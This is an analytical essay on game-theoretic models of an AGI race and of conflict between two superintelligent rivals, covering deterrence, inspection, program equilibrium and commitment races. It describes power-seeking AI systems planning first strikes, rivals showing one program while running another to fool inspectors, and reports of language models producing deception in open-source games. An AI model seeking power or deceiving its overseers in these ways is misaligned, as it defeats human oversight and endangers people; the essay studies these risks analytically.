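*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reached a more hopeful result. In its RAND model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller but still positive B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, each country loses c, which represents the shared danger.

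Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table shows the average result for one country.

| This country | Rival | Result if c is 10 | Result if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 74 | 54 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 26 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better to be careful too. The general condition for stable restraint is

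(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side, which is 24 here, is what a country gains by racing ahead of a careful rival.

In both columns, however, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 24 by accelerating as well. The shared danger cancels, just as it does for Tan. He says the results differ because the RAND model describes the choice before a race, whereas his own begins when the race is already under way. This is largely right, and the two can be combined by asking how likely the rival is to accelerate. A country should accelerate if that probability is greater than

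1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c

This has the same form as Schelling's attack threshold of 1 − h. When c is 30, the threshold is only 20 per cent, so modest distrust is enough to start the race. If c were 100, the threshold would be 76 per cent. A greater shared danger encourages restraint, as long as each side has some reason to expect restraint from the other. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion, describing the race as a trust dilemma in which states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to.

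Two newer models also leave room for cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation can emerge when the dangers of AI accumulate over time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's interest under certain conditions, and that the perceived harm from losing control of AI appears to be rising. None of these models can measure the actual size of the danger.

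Restraint may become harder as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which each country chooses one policy and keeps to it, and each year of careful development also brings a benefit. Suppose c is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any year, restraint is stable only if mutual care brings each country at least 1.6 more per year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 14. Even 1.6 may be unrealistic, since accelerating often brings better products sooner.

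### Checking an agreement

If states race mainly because they expect their rivals to, reliable inspection could make a large difference. Suppose a country thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is secretly accelerating, and would abandon caution if that chance were above 20 per cent. Inspectors who would catch 80 per cent of cheats, and never accuse an innocent state, find nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 12 per cent, so the country can remain careful.

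In the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that the most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, as well as large buildings and a great deal of electricity. These requirements help inspectors, but inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know who controls them or what they are used for, and a better algorithm can get more from the same chips. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could separate civilian from military computing, or permitted from forbidden work. His view is more cautious and more convincing than that of Katzke and Futerman, who expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

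Hardware could provide some of the missing evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. One solution is to give every chip two such processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also have to oversee the chip factories, keep a register of older chips that lack these processors, and search for secret stocks.

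Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, which offers some protection against a large secret training project. But stealing a finished model might require only one altered device, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it, so the testing offers almost no protection against such a theft.

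Inspection can also make the last stage of a race more dangerous. Tan expects good monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is still distant, because a leader who knows its rival is years behind can take time over safety. When one side gets close, the other learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose. The trailing side may then deploy an unsafe system of its own, or use what the inspectors have learned to choose which data centres to attack. An agreement that stopped both sides well before that point would be safer than one that only let them monitor each other.

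## Applying the test to two superintelligent rivals

An AI race might end with two superintelligences instead of one, or with two governments that each leave most military decisions to such a system. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so past crises are a poor guide to how one would behave. An analyst can still ask which premises of the 1958 argument would change.

Three works discuss conflict between AIs: Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online discussion list; *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein; and Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts from 2022. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which Goldstein wrote alone, covers only conflict between people and AI with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because a war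 with them would be too one-sided for bargaining theory to apply. His conclusions apply to two superintelligences only where his reasons for those conclusions also hold for them.

### What would survive

Software is easier to protect than a missile because its owner can copy it. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all the copies is 37 per cent if there are 100, but only about 0.004 per cent if there are 1,000. Copies could also ease Wohlstetter and Rowen's worry that a country has only one president. A superintelligence could leave a copy of itself, with authority to retaliate, at every missile base.

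To retaliate, a surviving copy needs computers to run on, electricity, and weapons or the factories to make them, all of which are much harder to hide or spread out than copies are. If a system depends on 20 large data centres and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, two will survive on average, however many copies are stored elsewhere. This is an inference from Wohlstetter's obstacles to retaliation, and it assumes that a superintelligence would still need large data centres. One that could run on ordinary computers all over the world would be much harder to disarm.

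Identical copies may also share a flaw, as missiles of one design do, so a cyberattack that disabled one could disable them all. Each copy with authority to fire also adds to the risk of a mistaken launch. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of firing by mistake in a year, the combined risk from 1,000 copies would be about 1 per cent. Requiring several copies to agree would reduce that risk, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by cutting the links between them.

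### What counts as a loss

Wohlstetter assumed that a government would dread losing tens of millions of its people. A reader commenting on the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI might not be deterred this way. It could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could restore the rest from backups and then expand unopposed. The essay's author partly agreed, replying that an agent which cares mainly about the distant future and can easily rebuild would need a much smaller advantage before it was willing to strike, but added that this depends on how easily an enemy can threaten what the agent values.

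Ellsberg's critical risk shows why backups could be dangerous. Suppose peace is worth 100 to a system, striking first 40 and being struck first 0. The critical risk is then 60 per cent. If backups let the winner of a war rebuild almost everything, striking first might be worth 90, and the critical risk would fall to 10 per cent. If the victim could rebuild nearly as well, so that being struck first was worth 80, the critical risk would rise to 50 per cent. Backups therefore make the balance safer only if they help the victim about as much as the attacker, and a copy that the winner will eventually find does little for the victim.

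If both sides can recover from a war with little loss, it is also harder to find a deal that both would keep. By Fearon's condition, such a deal exists only if going first raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. The limit is 50 percentage points if each side would lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, but only two points if each would lose 1 per cent.

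These inferences apply to a system that cares about little except its long-run share of resources. A system that valued the people it served would be as easy to deter as a humane government, even if it had backups of its software, because the backups would not bring those people back.

Some systems might even value their rival's losses. In one of the posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton and colleagues warn that training could produce this kind of spite. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can do well by harming an opponent at some cost to itself. Suppose war costs each side a quarter of the prize and going first brings no advantage. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war then covers half the prize. If each side counted 80 per cent of its rival's losses as its own gain, that range would shrink to about 6 per cent.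 Clifton and colleagues think an agent is unlikely to be so spiteful that it finds war costless, but milder spite would make every other cause of war worse.

Goldstein expects a war between AI and people to be hard to limit, because each side must have something the other can spare in return for restraint. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Two superintelligences would probably be more alike, so they could agree, for instance, to spare each other's backups, as Schelling wanted the superpowers to spare each other's cities.

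### What better knowledge would change

A superintelligence would presumably not make the mistake American intelligence made about the missile gap. Better estimates would prevent wars caused by exaggerated fear or false confidence, but they could also start others. Suppose two rivals each have a 20 per cent basic chance of attacking by mistake, and both believe that the value of surprise, h, is 0.5. Both wait, which is worth 0.64 to each. Then both correctly work out that their forces are more vulnerable than they thought and that h is 0.9. Attacking a rival that waits is now worth 0.72, so both attack and both end up with 0. Neither has made an error in this second estimate, and each knows exactly what the other knows, but they were safer with the mistaken estimate they held before.

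Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that even tiny differences between two sides' private estimates can make peace much harder to sustain, even when both estimates are very accurate. Two superintelligences would therefore have to share their estimates as well as improve them.

The two rivals might also disagree about who would win. Goldstein gives many reasons why AI and people would disagree about this. People find AI abilities hard to measure, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and they have no earlier war with each other to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI will never be more than an obedient tool, and so feel certain of winning. Mild overconfidence on both sides could be enough to rule out a deal. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and each side thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning what is left, each demands at least 52 per cent of the whole, and no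 split can give both sides that much.

Two superintelligences would be less likely to underestimate each other in this way, but they would have no record of earlier wars. If different companies had built them by different methods, they might also interpret the same evidence differently.

### Speed and a head start

Fast decisions are not dangerous in themselves. In Schelling's game with turns, only the total risk of a mistaken attack mattered, so a machine that played a hundred turns in a second would make the same choice as a slower one. Speed adds danger if each extra decision brings its own chance of error, or if events leave the rivals too little time to negotiate.

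Speed could also help, because two superintelligences could exchange thousands of proposals in the half hour or so that a missile takes to fly between continents. Two presidents might spend most of that time finding out what was happening. But Goldstein, following Schelling, worries that fast AI decisions would force people to decide quickly too, and that errors become more common with speed. This matters most when one government keeps a person in charge and its rival does not.

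A head start may matter more than reaction time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider two AI systems that seek power, one of which begins to develop before the other. The leader prepares an attack and the later system, which they call the laggard, prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

A leader that is 60 days ahead and needs six days to prepare its attack can strike before the laggard has started. If the leader is 15 days ahead and needs 30 days to prepare, a laggard that needs three days to prepare its defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and survives. The time each system needs before it can act at all cancels out if it is the same for both.

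Greater speed can change this result. Suppose both systems in the second example work ten times as fast, but the lead is still 15 days because it depends on when their developers started. The attack is now ready on day three and the defence on day 15, so the leader wins. If the lead also shrank tenfold, the laggard would still survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader that can attack to do so unless a failed attack would bring a heavy penalty. Suppose the leader values winning at 100, leaving the rival alone at 50, and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if it puts its chance of success above 17 per cent. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader would attack only if it put that chance above 75 per cent.

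They also conclude that ignorance could discourage a first strike. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear being attacked, so it will tend to defend. Having several rivals also discourages a strike. If an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of three rivals, its chance of beating all three is only 73 per cent.

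Political scientists usually expect better information to reduce the risk of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different conclusion because they assume the rivals cannot bargain. To defend this assumption, they follow Fearon in arguing that the leader would still gain by attacking after the laggard had made a concession. They accept, however, that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word.

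Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves out retaliation after a successful attack, the possibility that mattered most to Wohlstetter. In the model, a successful attack disables its victim for good, and a completed defence stops every attack. These assumptions come from cybersecurity, and they fit a contest over computer networks better than one between rivals with submarines. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not apply the model to a war between AI and people, partly because they expect such a war to look more like a conventional one.

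Goldstein's paper on AI and people adds that some bargains would shift power. If people and an AI disagree over whether it may improve itself, a compromise that allows a little improvement also makes the AI a little stronger. Two superintelligences could have the same dispute. Either might fear that a sudden jump in the other's abilities would leave it helpless. That fear would give it a reason to attack preventively, even if neither could gain from a surprise attack today.

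### Programs that can read each other

The strongest reason to expect the danger to disappear is that superintelligences might escape Fearon's commitment problem by making credible promises that governments can't. A government cannot show its rival what it will decide next year, but a program might be able to, because its decisions depend on code that the rival can read.

Open-source game theory studies this situation. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The main concept is program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) attributes the concept to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the underlying idea to a 1956 paper on bargaining, in which Schelling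 wrote that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives a very short example program by R. Preston McAfee, which cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own and otherwise defects. In Schelling's game, it would wait if the rival's program was identical and attack if it was not. Suppose h is 1.25, so each side would rather win by surprise than live in peace, and each can attack only through its program. The table shows what one side gets from three possible programs when its rival has submitted McAfee's.

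| This side's program | What happens | Value to this side |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee's | Both wait | 1 |
| Always attack | Both attack | 0 |
| Always wait | Only the rival attacks | −1.25 |

McAfee's program is the best reply to itself. In the ordinary game, each side would attack no matter what it expected the other to do, and both would get 0. When both run McAfee's program, both get 1, although neither has become more peaceful or more trusting.

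McAfee's program is fragile because it attacks any rival whose code differs from its own, even by a comma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this criticism of the early designs as a group. Later designs wait if they can prove that the other program will wait. Although this looks circular when both programs do it, a theorem in logic by Martin Löb shows that two such programs can each complete the proof, even if their code is different.

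With commitments of this kind, rivals could also draw lots to settle disputes over things they can't divide, because the loser's program would already be bound to accept the loss. Clifton and colleagues cite a general result by Ehud Kalai and others. It shows that if players know each other's values, can make conditional commitments and can use a shared lottery, they can reach in equilibrium any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each side more than it could secure alone.

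The result shows that peace is possible, but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a theorem that any pair of fixed actions stable in the ordinary game stays stable when players submit programs. If both sides submit "always attack", neither gains by changing its program alone. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found that programs that look certain to fight can cooperate. They concluded that the results of even single games between programs that are visible to each other are still poorly understood.

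Researchers have begun to test the idea on language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such programs, and models playing the games wrote code that analysed and adapted to the opponent's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports that experiments of this kind have produced both cooperation and deception. The programs in these games are short and the stakes are imaginary, so we can infer little about an arsenal from the results.

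### A joint successor

Two rivals could go further and replace themselves with one system that serves both. Dai compared this to the choice facing two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with what each is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the managers of the merged company may serve their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, because they could create a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

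A joint successor would control both missile powers' arsenals, leaving no rival to strike first. The handover would be dangerous, though, because a side that gave up all its missiles before the other had given up any would be defenceless. The two would therefore need to transfer their missiles in batches too small to make cheating worthwhile.

The rivals might also fear what they were building. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. He accepts that some systems might know how to give a successor the right goals, and could then improve themselves safely. His paper is about self-improvement, but the same fear would apply to a successor that controlled everything both rivals owned.

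Whether the rivals should build a successor depends on the alternative. When the alternative is a war worth 0, and a successor with the wrong goals would be as bad as a surprise attack at −1.25, they should build it if they think it is at least 56 per cent likely to serve them faithfully. If their forces are secure and peace is already worth 1, they should not build it.

### Where inspection could fail

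Reading a program is useful only if that program controls the weapons. A rival could show one version and run another, or keep a second system and a few missiles hidden from inspectors. Cryptography might help prove which program is running, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that such methods bring security risks. If the rivals are states that rely on superintelligence, a president could simply switch the software off and order a strike by telephone, so a promise built into the software wouldn't bind the state.

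The code may also be too complicated to understand. The behaviour of today's AI systems comes from billions of learned numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the system will do. Clifton and colleagues think something similar could be true of very advanced systems. The only way to learn how willing a rival was to fight might be to run computationally intensive simulations of it, and it might still be hard to confirm that the rival had revealed everything.

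Another objection is that an honest program may reveal its owner's weaknesses, just as the state with hidden missiles could not prove its strength without exposing them. Clifton and colleagues suggest that each system could copy itself, let the copies inspect each other in isolation, and allow them to report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. The copies might report that the missiles' owner has a 70 per cent chance of winning without saying where the missiles are. Each side could also agree to reveal its secrets only if the other had already bound itself not to exploit them. Clifton and colleagues say that agents able to do both always have an efficient settlement available. This is a good answer in principle, but it relies on the copies being unable to pass on anything else.

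Clifton and colleagues also point out that early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could design a trustworthy successor or examine a rival's code. Even systems with these skills might hesitate to use them, since if building a transparent successor takes months, the side that stops to build one may fall behind. Such systems would face much the same commitment problem as governments do.

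They also warn that matters could get worse if the rivals become slightly better at making commitments. A side that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and it may threaten more often if its threats are more believable.

### Racing to commit

Even with perfect inspection, the rivals would still have to decide how to divide the prize. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the ability to make binding commitments could start a race to make them. In his account, an agent that chooses purely by expected consequences gives way once it learns that its rival is irrevocably committed to a demand, because resisting would bring a worse result. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

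As Kokotajlo explains, "first" here means before learning about the other side's commitments, which need not mean earlier in time. A superintelligence that can predict its rival's demand just by thinking about it may already have learned too much to count as first.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out. The agenda gives no payoffs, so the table assumes that the sides split the resource equally if both wait, that a side which waits accepts 40 per cent if its rival has locked in 60, and that war is worth 0.25 to each.

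| | Rival locks in 60% | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **This side locks in 60%** | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| **This side waits** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Locking in is the better choice if the rival is less than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If each rival locks in 40 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing its plan, and their demands collide 16 per cent of the time. If war were worth 0 to each, each would lock in 20 per cent of the time, and their demands would collide 4 per cent of the time.

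A promise to withdraw the demand if it proves incompatible with the other side's may not help, because a rival that expected the withdrawal would have a reason to demand more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

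A more modest idea is to make conflicts less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AI systems will adopt safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how they bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategies they started with. In one of its examples, one system demands 50 per cent, another demands 80, and the second will set off a doomsday device if they fail to agree. Both add a clause to their programs that commits them to fight without the device if their demands conflict. They keep their original demands and do not have to agree on what is fair.

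The clause must also leave the sides' demands unchanged in practice. If they bargained harder because war had become less terrible, they could lose what they had gained. The research group recognises this problem and is studying when agents would have an incentive to take part.

### Two versions of the same standoff

Suppose that each of the two states, with its 200 three-warhead missiles, has handed its military decisions to a superintelligence that reasons perfectly. Better guidance has raised a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 50 to 90 per cent. Both systems know that two warheads on every silo would now leave the victim with about two missiles instead of 50.

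Whether they attack still depends on the value of surprise and on each side's basic chance of attacking by mistake, which can come from faulty equipment or from people with access to the weapons. The first two columns of the table are assumptions, and the other two show what the systems do and what the result is worth to each. In the last column, each system can verify the program that controls the other's missiles, and each program will wait if the other is bound to wait.

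| Value of surprise, h | Basic chance, each side | No binding commitments | Binding commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | Both wait: 1 | Both wait: 1 |
| 0.9 | 15% | Both attack: 0 | Both wait: 0.72 |
| 1.25 | 0% | Both attack: 0 | Both wait: 1 |

Without binding commitments, perfect reasoners keep the peace only in the first row, and only if each is confident that the other will choose restraint when it suits them both. In the second row, the 15 per cent risk of attack exceeds the 10 per cent threshold, so fear leads both to strike. In the third row, neither fears a mistake, but each prefers a successful surprise attack to peace. Both systems can see that mutual restraint would be better for them, but neither can give the other a reason to expect it.

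Binding commitments remove both reasons to attack deliberately. They can't prevent accidents, so the chance of war in the second row is still 28 per cent, and reducing it would require better equipment or stricter control over the people involved.

The last column also assumes that nobody can forge a program. Suppose that, in the third row, each side thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has found a way to show one program and run another. Such a rival would attack, because it values a surprise attack more than peace. An honest side that signed would get 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.25, or 0.55, on average, which is still better than the certain war that would follow a refusal. Signing stops being worthwhile when the chance of forgery is above about 44 per cent. If the two sides first protected their missiles well enough to lower h to 0.1, forgery would matter much less, because even a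 side that could cheat would prefer peace.
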